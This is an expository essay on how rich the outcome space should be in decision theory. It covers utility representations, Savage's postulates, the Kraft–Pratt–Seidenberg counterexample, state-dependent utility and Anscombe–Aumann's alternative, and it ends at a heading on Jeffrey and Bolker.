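# How rich an outcome space should be in decision theory

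## Outcomes, acts and utility representations

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices depend, or ought to depend, on the agent's beliefs and wants. Its standard models represent the agent's wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. They usually represent the agent's beliefs with a probability function, which assigns a number to each way the facts might turn out. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, as the model describes it, and the outcome space is the set of all outcomes the model distinguishes.

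The mathematics does not determine what goes into the set of outcomes. Someone choosing a holiday may end up in Bangkok, in Bangkok in the rain, or in Bangkok in the rain after turning down a cheaper trip, and the modeller has to decide which of these are separate outcomes. If the descriptions are too coarse, they can leave out things the agent cares about, and sensible preferences then look inconsistent. Very fine descriptions can make almost any pattern of choice look consistent, and they require the agent to compare outcomes that nobody would ever have to choose between. Decision theorists have chosen quite different levels of detail, partly because they use utilities for different purposes.

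### The omelet example

Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced it in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) with the example of a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must either use a sixth egg, which is unbroken and possibly rotten, or waste it.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
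|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet; five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet; a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet; a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet; one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Each column is a state, which is a full description of the facts that the agent is uncertain about and does not control. Each cell holds an outcome, which Savage called a consequence and defined as anything that may happen to the person. Outcomes can include money, health, the approval of friends, and even the will of God. Two acts with the same outcome in every state do not differ in any way that the agent cares about, so Savage identified an act with its row in the table. Formally, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. For example, breaking the egg into the bowl is the function f with f(good) = six-egg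 omelet and f(rotten) = no omelet and five good eggs wasted.

Even here, the decision depends on how finely outcomes are described. Suppose the modeller leaves out the washing-up. Breaking the egg into the saucer then yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, and no other act does better in either state. The decision is therefore trivial unless the outcomes include whether there is a saucer to wash.

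If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelet, the states in the table no longer determine every outcome. Savage's remedy was to add states. The egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either would or would not spoil the omelet, which makes four states. He dealt with later decisions in a similar way, by adding acts. A cook who ruins the omelet must decide what to eat instead, so "break it into the bowl" should be split into several acts, one of which is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast if the omelet is ruined.

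Filling each gap in the model therefore requires a bigger model. Savage saw that, at the limit, the agent makes one choice, now, among complete plans for the rest of life, a task he called "utterly ridiculous". In practice, people use what he called a small world, a simplified problem that ignores most distinctions. He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for selecting one.

### Ranking by numbers

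Decision theory represents an agent's preferences as a ranking. A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ≺ B means that the agent finds B strictly better, and A ~ B means that the agent is indifferent. Theorists usually start by assuming that the ranking is complete, so that for any A and B either A ≼ B or B ≼ A, and transitive, so that if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. A ranking with both properties is called a weak order.

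Completeness is more plausible for some outcome spaces than for others, depending on what they contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* contrasts a set of investment portfolios, which an agent can probably rank, with a set that includes both "two more people learn to read" and "two more people reach the age of sixty". Transitivity has a more direct defence. An agent who strictly prefers A to C, but finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay to get A back.

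A utility function u represents the ranking if u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B. For a finite space, every weak order has such a function, because the modeller can number the options from worst to best and give tied options the same number. If u represents the ranking, so does any other function that puts the options in the same order. Theorists therefore call u "unique up to ordinal transformation", meaning that the preferences fix only the order of the utilities. Any feature of u that changes under these transformations carries no information about the agent.

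Expected utility makes no sense for ordinal numbers, because changing the numbers can reverse a comparison of averages even when the agent's ranking stays the same. Suppose two options have utilities 2 and 4, and another two have utilities 0 and 5. An even chance between the first two averages 3, and an even chance between the other two averages 2.5. The modeller may replace 5 with 10, since this preserves the order of the four options. The second average then becomes 5, which is higher than the first.

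### Infinite spaces

When the space is infinite, a complete and transitive ranking may not have even an ordinal utility function. The extra condition it needs goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor and the economist Gérard Debreu. A subset D of the space is order-dense if, whenever A ≺ B, D contains some d with A ≼ d ≼ B. A complete and transitive ranking has a real-valued utility function exactly when the space has a countable order-dense subset, meaning one whose members can be listed as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) states the theorem in this form and distinguishes the condition from a stronger one of Cantor's, which requires d to lie strictly between A and B. The stronger condition isn't necessary, since a space of two outcomes, one better than the other, has a utility function but no outcome strictly between them.

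A short construction shows that the condition suffices. Give each dₖ in the list the weight 1/2ᵏ. Let u(A) be the total weight of the listed items worse than A, minus the total weight of those better than A. Indifferent options get the same number. Suppose A ≺ B. Moving from A to B never lowers the total, and the item d between them raises it. If d is worse than B, its weight is added for B but not for A. If d is exactly as good as B, its weight is subtracted for A but not for B. So u(A) < u(B). When the whole space is countable, D can be the space itself, so every weak order on a countable space has a utility function, a result that Fishburn, in *Ordinal measurement*, calls fundamental.

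Conversely, the rational numbers are a countable order-dense subset of the real line, so any ranking that can be embedded in the line has one too. *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (Varma, 1989) traces the modern proof that a utility function exists to Cantor's theorem on ordered sets, and the usual proof that it is continuous to a theorem of Debreu's in real analysis.

The standard example of a ranking without a utility function is the lexicographic ranking, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. For example, an agent might compare jobs by safety and look at pay only when two jobs are equally safe. Let each job be a pair of real numbers (a, b), with a for safety and b for pay. Suppose a utility function u represents this ranking.

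1. For every a, the job (a, 1) is better than (a, 0), so u(a, 0) < u(a, 1). Between these two numbers lies an interval, and every interval contains a rational number. Pick one and call it r(a).
2. If a′ is greater than a, then (a′, 0) is better than (a, 1), because safety comes first. The interval for a′ lies wholly above the interval for a, so r(a′) and r(a) are different.
3. Each real number a now has a rational number of its own. But the real numbers are uncountable and the rationals are countable, so this is impossible, and u does not exist.

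The same failure occurs whatever the range of the coordinates. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) describes it for pairs of numbers between 0 and 1.

The argument used only two levels of pay, 0 and 1, so splitting each outcome in two can be enough to rule out a utility function. A ranking by safety alone has the utility function a, but once a yes-or-no feature breaks ties, no utility function represents the ranking. This happens because the agent gives safety strict priority and safety has uncountably many levels. If safety had only countably many levels, the agent could put it first and still have a utility function, however finely pay varied.

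Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticised finance textbooks, singling out Fama and Miller for claiming that comparability and transitivity are sufficient for a real-valued utility function to exist when the alternatives are lists of real numbers. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that any transitive ordering of alternatives has a utility if its values can be vectors of real numbers, compared lexicographically, instead of single numbers. Varma points out that these vectors sometimes need more than a countably infinite number of components.

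### What lotteries add

An ordinal utility gives little information about any one outcome. Suppose a traveller ranks holidays in Amsterdam (A), Bangkok (B) and Cardiff (C) as A ≺ B ≺ C. If we set u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 1, u(B) can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. The ranking is the same whether the traveller finds Bangkok almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, got the missing information by having the agent rank lotteries as well as outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of C and a 1/4 chance of A. If the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility, this indifference fixes u(B) at 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, whereas the ranking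 of A, B and C alone allowed a whole interval of values.

The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. If we assign 1 to A and 5 to C instead, the same judgement gives B a utility of 4, three quarters of the way from 1 to 5, and the new function is 4u + 1, where u is the original. In general, two utility functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries in this way differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant, so utility is now unique up to positive linear transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either scale.

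All this took for granted that the traveller values lotteries by expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives it from conditions on preference. Let x, y and z be lotteries over a finite set of prizes, which play the part of Savage's consequences, and let λx + (1 − λ)z be the lottery that gives x with probability λ and z otherwise. Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility*, states the axioms as follows, here in terms of strict preference:

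- **Ordering.** The ranking of lotteries is a weak order. (This combines completeness and transitivity, which many presentations count separately.)
- **Independence.** If x is better than y, and 0 < λ < 1, then λx + (1 − λ)z is better than λy + (1 − λ)z.
- **Continuity.** If x is better than y and y is better than z, then some mixture of x and z is better than y, and some other mixture of x and z is worse than y, each with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

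Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the prizes such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x), the sum of each prize's utility weighted by its probability. The function is unique up to positive linear transformation.

The proof follows the holiday example. For each prize, continuity and independence together imply that there is a probability at which the agent is indifferent between that prize and a gamble that gives the best prize with that probability and the worst prize otherwise. This probability is the prize's utility. By independence, the modeller can then replace every prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which leaves a two-stage lottery on the best and worst prizes alone. Its overall chance of the best prize equals the expected utility of the original lottery, and the agent prefers a larger chance of the best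 prize.

The last step treats a two-stage lottery as identical to the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. This choice of description means that the model cannot represent an agent's preference for the suspense of a second draw unless the modeller includes suspense in the outcomes.

The continuity axiom restricts utilities to single real numbers. Without it, as Fishburn notes, they might be vectors or non-standard numbers. An agent with lexicographic priorities is a natural example. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries such a risk. This is a good reply to someone who doesn't live by the priority they report, but it doesn't show that living by it would be irrational.

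The experimental evidence against independence is stronger. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, discuss a well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In it, 82% of people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, and 83% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Each lottery in the second pair gives a one-quarter chance of the corresponding lottery in the first pair and a three-quarter chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both pairs. The violation may be small, since under a standard model fitted to such behaviour, raising the 25% chance to 27% would have removed the conflict.

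Chambers and Echenique also prove a general result about agents who nearly satisfy the theory. Suppose an agent's valuation of a compound lottery, measured as an equivalent chance of the best prize, always differs by less than ε from what the exact theory requires. Then, under some mild conditions, a utility that fits the agent's preferences lies within (n − 1)ε of an expected utility for any lottery with n possible prizes, where n is at least two. If ε is 0.02, the bound is 0.02 for a lottery with two prizes and 0.2 for a lottery with eleven, on a scale from 0 to 1. A modeller who splits outcomes more finely puts more prizes into each lottery, and so gets a weaker guarantee from the same ε.

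### Structural and necessary axioms

An axiom is necessary if every preference that has the representation in question satisfies it. Transitivity is an example. If u(A) ≤ u(B) and u(B) ≤ u(C), then u(A) ≤ u(C), so an agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function. A structural axiom requires that there be enough objects of preference, or objects of a suitable kind, and a preference can have the representation without satisfying it. Fishburn, whose survey covers theories up to 1980, also recognises mixed axioms, which constrain the preferences and the structure together. One such axiom requires the agent to strictly prefer something to something else. An agent who is indifferent between everything violates it but still has a utility function, which gives every option the same number.

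If an agent's preferences violate a necessary axiom, no utility function fits them, and a theorist who treats the theory as a standard of rationality will say that the preferences should change. If a structural axiom fails, the agent may have done nothing wrong, since the modeller's set of objects may be too small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly classes two of Savage's axioms as structural, one that rules out total indifference and one that requires finely divisible events.

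A countable order-dense subset is necessary for a real-valued utility, although the condition sounds structural. Economists often replace it with a topological assumption that, according to *Ordinal measurement*, is sufficient but not necessary. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, ordering, independence and continuity are all necessary. The structural assumption is that the agent's domain of preference includes every mixture of every two lotteries, including mixtures of mixtures. Lists of numbered axioms do not highlight this assumption.

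A theory can do without structural assumptions only if its axioms are less clear. Marcel Richter found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a version of Savage's model with finitely many states and outcomes, but it involves abstract polynomial rings, and Fishburn judged it "very complex and nonintuitive". Simple axioms seem to require a rich structure, and Fishburn saw this conflict between simple axioms and modest structure behind many developments in the field.

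Utility representations often depend on assumptions about the outcome space. Ramsey's theory needs infinitely many outcomes, with arbitrarily fine gradations of utility between them. In 1956, Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes needed only finitely many, but they had to make the strong assumption that neighbouring outcomes are equally spaced in utility.

### The burden on the agent

A larger outcome space can represent more preferences. Representing the cook's dislike of washing-up requires outcomes that mention the saucer, and representing the strength of the traveller's liking for Bangkok requires lotteries. But each addition requires more judgements from the agent. In the three-city example, the agent needed to make only one indifference judgement beyond ranking the cities, because the axioms determined the remaining preferences. For each further city, the agent must place it in the ranking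 and make another indifference judgement.

In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers living on a boat for a year. She starts with a table that records only whether a storm damages the boat. But she also cares whether she will have enough money, and even exactly how much, so the table should distinguish many more outcomes. A table that covered everything she cares about would be too large to use. She also reports the worry that the axioms would hardly constrain her if outcomes were described finely enough.

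Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists do not require an agent to have ranked everything in the space. They require only that the agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that someone could complete them without breaking the other axioms. This makes a large space much less demanding, but judgements the agent has not made cannot help determine utilities. If the traveller has no view about any gamble between Amsterdam and Cardiff, u(B) could again be anywhere between 0 and 1.

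## Savage: ranking every function from states to outcomes

Savage wanted to derive an agent's beliefs and values from their preferences, without assuming either. People's preferences among the options they actually face are rarely enough for this. Suppose the cook breaks the sixth egg straight into the bowl. He may be confident that the egg is good, or he may have serious doubts but hate washing saucers. We can't tell which from his ranking of the three acts in the omelet table, because any two of those acts have different outcomes in both states.

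Hypothetical acts can separate the two explanations. A theorist can find out how probable the cook thinks a good egg is by offering him a choice between a prize if the egg is good and the same prize if a coin lands heads. The prizes are identical, so only his beliefs can explain his choice. The theorist can find out how much he minds washing the saucer by holding the events fixed and varying the outcome in one of them. Making such comparisons for any event and any outcome requires acts that combine events and outcomes freely. This is the best argument for the all-acts assumption, which requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes. (The philosopher John Broome calls it the rectangular field assumption.) The omelet table has two states and six outcomes, so the cook must rank 36 acts, although only three are open to him and some of the others are physically impossible.

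Savage's proof uses not quite every function from states to outcomes. Gaifman and Liu list its three requirements in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. First, every outcome must have a constant act, which yields that outcome in every state. Second, for any two acts and any event, there must be an act that matches one of them if the event occurs and the other if it doesn't. Third, there must be a very large number of events.

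### The seven postulates

An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. An agent prefers f to g given an event if the agent prefers f to g once both acts have been altered to agree outside that event. An event is null if, given that event, the agent is indifferent between all acts, which in effect means that the agent ignores the possibility. In plain words, Savage's postulates are:

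- **P1.** The ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- **P2.** If two acts agree outside an event, the preference between them does not depend on what they yield there. (Many authors call this the sure-thing principle.)
- **P3.** One outcome is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good given any event that is not null.
- **P4.** If the agent would rather bet on one event than on another for some prize, the agent would also do so for any other prize.
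- **P5.** The agent strictly prefers some constant act to another.
- **P6.** If f is better than g, then for any outcome x the states can be divided into finitely many events, such that f stays better than g when either act is changed to yield x throughout any one of them.
- **P7.** If, given an event, f is at least as good as every outcome that g might yield there, then f is at least as good as g given that event. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".

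P3 and P4 separate tastes from beliefs. P3 requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and P4 requires that the prize not affect which event seems more probable. In 2020 Lorenz Hartmann showed that P3 follows from the other postulates. P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

### From bets to comparisons of probability

A bet on rain is an act that yields a good outcome, such as £100, if it rains, and a worse one, such as £0, if it doesn't. Savage defined "rain is at least as probable as snow" to mean that the agent finds a bet on rain at least as good as a bet on snow. By P4, raising the prize to £200 in both bets would not change how the agent ranks them. By P2, adding the same event to both bets would not change the ranking either, provided that event can't occur with rain or snow. For example, if the agent would rather bet on rain than on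 snow, and fog can't occur with either, the agent would also rather bet on "rain or fog" than on "snow or fog".

The resulting comparisons satisfy four conditions that Bruno de Finetti had proposed: they are complete and transitive, no event is less probable than the impossible event, the certain event is more probable than the impossible one, and adding the same event, disjoint from both sides, to each side leaves a comparison unchanged. An ordering of events that meets these conditions is called a comparative probability ordering. Savage needs only two outcomes, one better than the other, to derive it.

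It would be natural to expect that some probability function matches every such ordering. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that this is false, even with only five states. An ordering of the kind they found can be built by giving the states a, b, c, d and e the weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and ranking events by total weight. Between events that have no state in common, this leaves exactly four ties. Break them as follows:

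- {d} is less probable than {a, c} (6 each).
- {b, c} is less probable than {a, d} (7 each).
- {a, e} is less probable than {c, d} (11 each).
- {a, c, d} is less probable than {b, e} (12 each).

Every other tie comes from one of these four by adding the same states to both sides, so de Finetti's last condition determines how to break it. At most two events have the same weight, so breaking the ties cannot create a cycle, and the ordering satisfies all four conditions.

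Suppose a probability function p matched it. The left-hand sides of the four comparisons would add up to 2p(a) + p(b) + 2p(c) + 2p(d) + p(e). The right-hand sides would add up to the same sum, so that sum would have to be less than itself. An agent who ranks £100 bets by this ordering satisfies P1 to P5, yet no probability function represents the agent's beliefs.

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found necessary and sufficient conditions for the finite case, but they form an infinite list that rules out every set of comparisons that cancel in this way. Even when a probability exists, a finite ordering usually doesn't determine it uniquely. If there are two states and a is more probable than b, p(a) can be anything above 1/2. Some orderings do determine it, such as one that ranks two states as equally probable. According to *Unique subjective probability on finite sets* (1989), the number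 of distributions that some ordering determines uniquely is small when there are few states but grows rapidly as states are added.

### From comparisons to numbers

P6 closes the gap because, applied to bets, it implies that if A is more probable than B, the states can be divided into parts so improbable that A is still more probable than B together with any one of them. The five-state ordering violates this condition. In that ordering, {a, c} is more probable than {d}, but adding even the least probable state, a, to {d} reverses the comparison, and a cannot be divided further.

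Savage defended P6 with a coin-tossing argument, which Neth (2023) repeats in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*. If an agent thinks A is more probable than B, the agent can surely imagine tossing a coin so many times that adding any particular sequence of heads and tails to B would still leave B less probable than A. The coin need not be fair. The argument is plausible if the agent's model already includes coin tosses, but Neth observes that rationality hardly requires anyone to divide events so finely. He regards P6 as a structural axiom that makes beliefs measurable.

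With P6, the proof can split any non-null event into two equally probable halves. It first divides the event into two main parts and a remainder, chosen so that either main part, together with the remainder, is at least as probable as the other main part. It then moves some of the remainder into the main parts, so that what is left is no more probable than what was moved. Each repetition at least halves the remainder, which eventually becomes less probable than any given non-null event. One half is everything ever placed in the first main part, and the other is the rest of the event.

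Halving the halves gives four equally probable events, then eight, and after ten rounds 1,024. If the agent ranks rain as at least as probable as 307 of these together, but less probable than 308, its probability lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024 (about 0.2998 and 0.3008). Further rounds narrow the interval to a single number. That number is unique because any probability function that matches the agent's ordering must give each of n equally probable parts the probability 1/n. Neth compares the method to measuring the area of a figure by laying finer and finer grids over it and counting squares.

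### From probabilities to utilities

Once events have probabilities, every act with finitely many outcomes corresponds to a lottery. Savage proved that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that correspond to the same lottery, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to these lotteries. In the holiday example, the lottery that the traveller compared with Bangkok for certain becomes an act that yields Cardiff if some event occurs and Amsterdam otherwise.

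The proof needs a constant act for every outcome here, since "Bangkok for certain" means Bangkok in every state. P7 then extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. By the theorem, the agent ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function unique up to positive linear transformation. The probabilities are finitely additive, meaning they add up over finitely many disjoint events but perhaps not over an infinite sequence of them. Savage deliberately left out the stronger property, which he thought too mathematically sophisticated to demand of every rational agent.

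### What the richness forces

P6 cannot hold in a model with finitely many states. Such a model would have a least probable non-null event. P6 would require dividing the states into parts less probable than this event, so every part would have to be null. But finitely many null events cannot add up to the certain event.

Infinitely many states are not enough to make the probabilities unique. Wakker's *Misunderstandings about Savage (1954)* gives an example that can be pictured as a dart landing on a line between 0 and 1. The dart has a 2/3 chance of hitting the exact midpoint and otherwise lands anywhere with equal chance. Events are finite unions of intervals. Changing 2/3 to 3/4 gives a different probability function but the same ordering of events, because any event that includes the midpoint is still more probable than any event that doesn't, and length still decides all other comparisons.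 P6 excludes the example, because in any finite division of the line one part includes the midpoint, and that part is more probable than, say, the interval from 0.6 to 0.7.

Peter Fishburn proved that utility must be bounded in Savage's full framework, meaning that every outcome's utility lies between two fixed numbers. In *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, Cassese (2023) traces this to the framework's infinite sequence of disjoint, non-null events and its requirement that every function from states to outcomes be an act.

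Suppose utility had no upper bound. Take disjoint events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and choose an outcome for each with a utility of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. The function that yields these outcomes on these events is an act, so the agent must rank it. Each event contributes at least 1 to its expected utility, so the sum is infinite and the act has no real-valued expected utility. An agent who values each additional life saved as much as the last, without limit, therefore falls outside the theory. None of the seven postulates explicitly limits values. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for lotteries with finitely many prizes implies no such limit, because the agent doesn't have to rank infinite gambles of this sort.

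### When utility depends on the state

The uniqueness of Savage's probabilities depends on a convention. Suppose an agent gives two states probability 1/2 each and has the same utility function u in both. An act that yields x in one state and y in the other has the expected utility u(x)/2 + u(y)/2. Now suppose instead that the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and that the agent's utility function is 3u/4 in the first state and 3u/2 in the second. The act's expected utility is

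2/3 × 3u(x)/4 + 1/3 × 3u(y)/2 = u(x)/2 + u(y)/2.

The two descriptions imply the same preferences between acts, so no choice between acts can distinguish them. Preferences determine only the product of a state's probability and the scale of utility in that state. P3 and P4 do not help, since they restrict only preferences. Savage's probabilities are unique only among representations that use one utility function for all states.

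Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage, with an example that Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, adapts. A woman's husband is paralysed, and she thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, say three times as much, because they could enjoy it together. In her choices between small bets, recovery has a weight of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and continued paralysis a weight of 0.9. An observer who assumed that her utility for money was the same in both states would conclude that she gives recovery a probability of 0.3/1.2, or 25%. Savage replied that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until someone found something better.

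Some theorists deny that there is a problem, because both descriptions predict the same choices. Tsakas answers that we often want to know people's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their choices. For instance, an investor may ask a property expert about future house prices to make her own decisions, without caring how the expert would bet. This seems right, and it also counts against the case for the all-acts assumption, because even a ranking of every act does not separate belief from value unless the theorist adds a premise about value.

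Describing outcomes more finely is one way to make that premise plausible. In Savage's picnic example, someone must buy either a tennis racket or a bathing suit. Which is better to own depends on whether the picnic is near water, so Savage said the outcomes should be experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends. Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that this makes constant acts harder to imagine. Someone can own a racket in any state, but cannot easily enjoy a swim where there is no water.

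Tsakas enlarges the state space instead. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting a placebo, and his wife does not care which he got once she knows whether he has recovered. Bets that hold his health fixed can then reveal how probable she thinks the placebo is given recovery, and how probable given no recovery. If these probabilities are 1/4 and 9/16, she thinks recovery is three times as probable on the drug as on the placebo, and failure to recover is 9/7 times as probable on the placebo as on the drug. Both ratios hold only if her probability of recovery is 10% on the placebo and 30% on the drug. The 10% is the belief the observer wanted. The method still assumes that utility is independent of some variable, but the observer can choose a variable for which this is credible.

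### Anscombe and Aumann's alternative

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler theory, in which an act assigns to each state a lottery over outcomes instead of a single outcome. They called the uncertainty about states a horse race, and they called the lotteries roulette because everyone agrees on their chances. An agent who is indifferent between getting £100 if a certain horse wins and a roulette bet with a 30% chance of £100 gives that horse a probability of 0.3. The theory does not need to divide the states, so it works with two states as well as infinitely many.

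They apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of ordering, independence and continuity to acts, and add two more. At least one act must be strictly better than another, and if one act's lottery is at least as good as another's in every state, the first act must be at least as good overall.

Independence rules out the five-state ordering directly. Suppose a roulette wheel selects one of the four less probable events in the list, each with a chance of 1/4, and the agent gets a £100 bet on that event. Suppose a second arrangement does the same with the four more probable events. Independence requires the agent to prefer the second arrangement, since each of its bets is better than its counterpart in the first. But both arrangements give a 1/2 chance of winning if the true state is a, c or d, and a 1/4 chance if it is b or e, so they are the same act, and the agent cannot prefer an act to itself.

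The theory puts objective chances into the outcome space, so it does not derive all probability from preference, which was Savage's aim. It also does not reduce the number of acts, since the agent must rank every assignment of lotteries to states. Cassese notes that with infinitely many states, this requirement again implies that no act can have unbounded utility. As in Savage's theory, its probabilities are unique only if utility does not depend on the state.

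### Fewer events

Savage's halving procedure ends by combining infinitely many pieces into one event. He therefore assumed that events form a σ-algebra, a collection closed under countably infinite unions and intersections. The assumption is odd in a theory that makes probabilities only finitely additive, and it requires at least as many states as there are real numbers. Savage admitted it was peculiar but saw no way to avoid it.

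Gaifman and Liu avoid it by leaving a remainder at each halving. They divide the set of all states into two main parts and a remainder, then repeatedly divide each main part in the same way, keeping all the remainders. After k rounds there are 2ᵏ main parts and 2ᵏ − 1 remainders. The hard part of the proof is showing that the remainders together can be made less probable than any chosen event that is not null. To show this, they divide each remainder too and share the pieces among the main parts on either side, so that every main part grows or stays the same.

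They then add the whole remainder to one of the main parts. The parts are not exactly equal, but any r + 1 of them are together at least as probable as any r. Savage had already shown, without using infinite unions, that divisions of this kind into arbitrarily many parts determine a unique probability function.

Without the σ-algebra, events no longer divide exactly. Some events have probabilities as close to 1/2 as one likes, but perhaps none has a probability of exactly 1/2. However, the model can then have countably many states and events. Gaifman and Liu report a construction that starts from a finite model with a probability function and keeps splitting its states until P6 holds. It can also ensure that no event has probability 1/n for any whole number n above 1. De Finetti and Bernard Koopman had assumed that the states can be divided into any number of equally probable events. Savage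 found P6 more intuitive than their axiom and was puzzled that P6 seemed to imply it. The construction shows that P6 implies their axiom only with the help of the σ-algebra.

Wakker (1981), in *Agreeing Probability Measures for Comparative Probability Structures*, had already proved that the probability function exists for events closed only under finite combinations, using conditions that are together equivalent to P6 for bets. He noted that others had often claimed this result, but that every proof he had found worked only for σ-algebras. Other results do not use P6. For example, Fishburn (1975), in *Weak Comparative Probability on Infinite Sets*, obtained a probability function that gives A a higher number than B whenever A is more probable than B, without guaranteeing the converse.

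### Fewer constant acts

Gaifman and Liu also require only two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers to the other, instead of a constant act for every outcome. Savage's derivation of probabilities needs no more constant acts than these. To extend it to utilities, they assign 0 to the outcome of the worse act and 1 to the outcome of the better one, and measure the utility of every other outcome only in states where it can occur.

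Suppose the cook gives a good egg a probability of 0.8. Consider the act that yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and the worse constant outcome if it is rotten. Look for an event, within the states where the egg is good, such that the cook would be equally happy with the better constant outcome on that event and the worse one everywhere else. If the event has probability 0.6, the omelet's utility is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The cook never has to imagine a good six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg. (Outcomes better than the better constant act, or worse than the worse one, need a small variation of the method.)

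The result covers only acts with finitely many outcomes, so P7 is unnecessary. This also removes the argument for bounded utility, which needed an act with infinitely many outcomes. Savage had considered this restriction. He conceded that practical outcomes are finite in number, since even the length of a life can be rounded to the nearest microsecond, but he objected that the same reasoning would make infinite sets irrelevant to all applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his system is a philosophical foundation for probability, and that he gave up countable additivity, a convenient mathematical assumption, on philosophical grounds. Their reply is convincing for a theory of the decisions people face, which involve finitely many options and outcomes.

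Another drawback of the smaller set of acts is that the value of most outcomes can vary with the state unless an extra assumption prevents it. This is easier to see in the 2015 version of the theorem, where Gaifman and Liu write the utility of an outcome x as u(P, x), with P the event on which x occurs, and allow two acts to differ in value even if they give the same outcomes the same probabilities. In their later paper, they write u(x). This is justified only if the omelet has the same utility on every event where it can occur, and P3 no longer guarantees that for an outcome without a constant act.

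### Weaker aims and weaker axioms

Measuring only an agent's beliefs requires axioms on far fewer preferences. Neth places axioms only on bets with two outcomes, one better than the other. The agent must rank bets with the same prizes completely and transitively, must find the better prize for certain at least as good as any bet on it, and must keep the same preference between two bets when the same disjoint event is added to both. Together with P4, P5 and P6 for bets, these axioms yield a unique probability function. The agent may find almost all other options incomparable and may violate expected utility, for instance as Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did.

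Neth argues that this also lets decision theory give advice. If a theorem gives probabilities only for agents who already maximise expected utility, telling them to do so is useless. His own result still needs infinitely many states and yields no utilities.

Cassese instead takes as given both the utility of each outcome and a numerical value for each act, and asks when the value of an act is an expectation of its utility. He needs the set of acts to include two constant acts and the acts that result from pasting them into others. His condition, coherence, requires that if one weighted combination of finitely many acts has at least as much weighted utility as another in every state, it also has at least as much weighted value. Coherence holds exactly when the value of every act is its expected utility plus a term that is zero for acts whose utility is bounded. Dropping the all-acts assumption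 thus removes the bound on utility that Fishburn found, but the theory no longer derives utility from choice.

Davidson and Suppes's finite theory, in *A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility*, requires the agent to rank much less than Savage's does. As in Ramsey's theory, the first step is to find an event with a probability of one half, which is then used to measure utilities. The agent never has to choose between a gamble and a sure thing, so the comparisons don't require constant acts, but the outcomes must be equally spaced in utility.

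Two 2026 papers relax other parts of the framework. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* drops completeness from a quantum version of Anscombe and Aumann's theory but keeps independence and a continuity condition. It represents the agent with a set of utility functions instead of one. *Revealed Rationality* starts from a finite record of choices, because nobody ever observes a ranking of all acts. It uses a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito about an agent who buys amounts of money payable in different states at given prices. The theorem gives a condition on the record that holds exactly when some positive probabilities and some concave utility function for money would explain every purchase. A finite record can therefore refute expected utility without any hypothetical acts, but it will usually fit many combinations of probabilities and utilities.

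## Jeffrey and Bolker: ranking propositions

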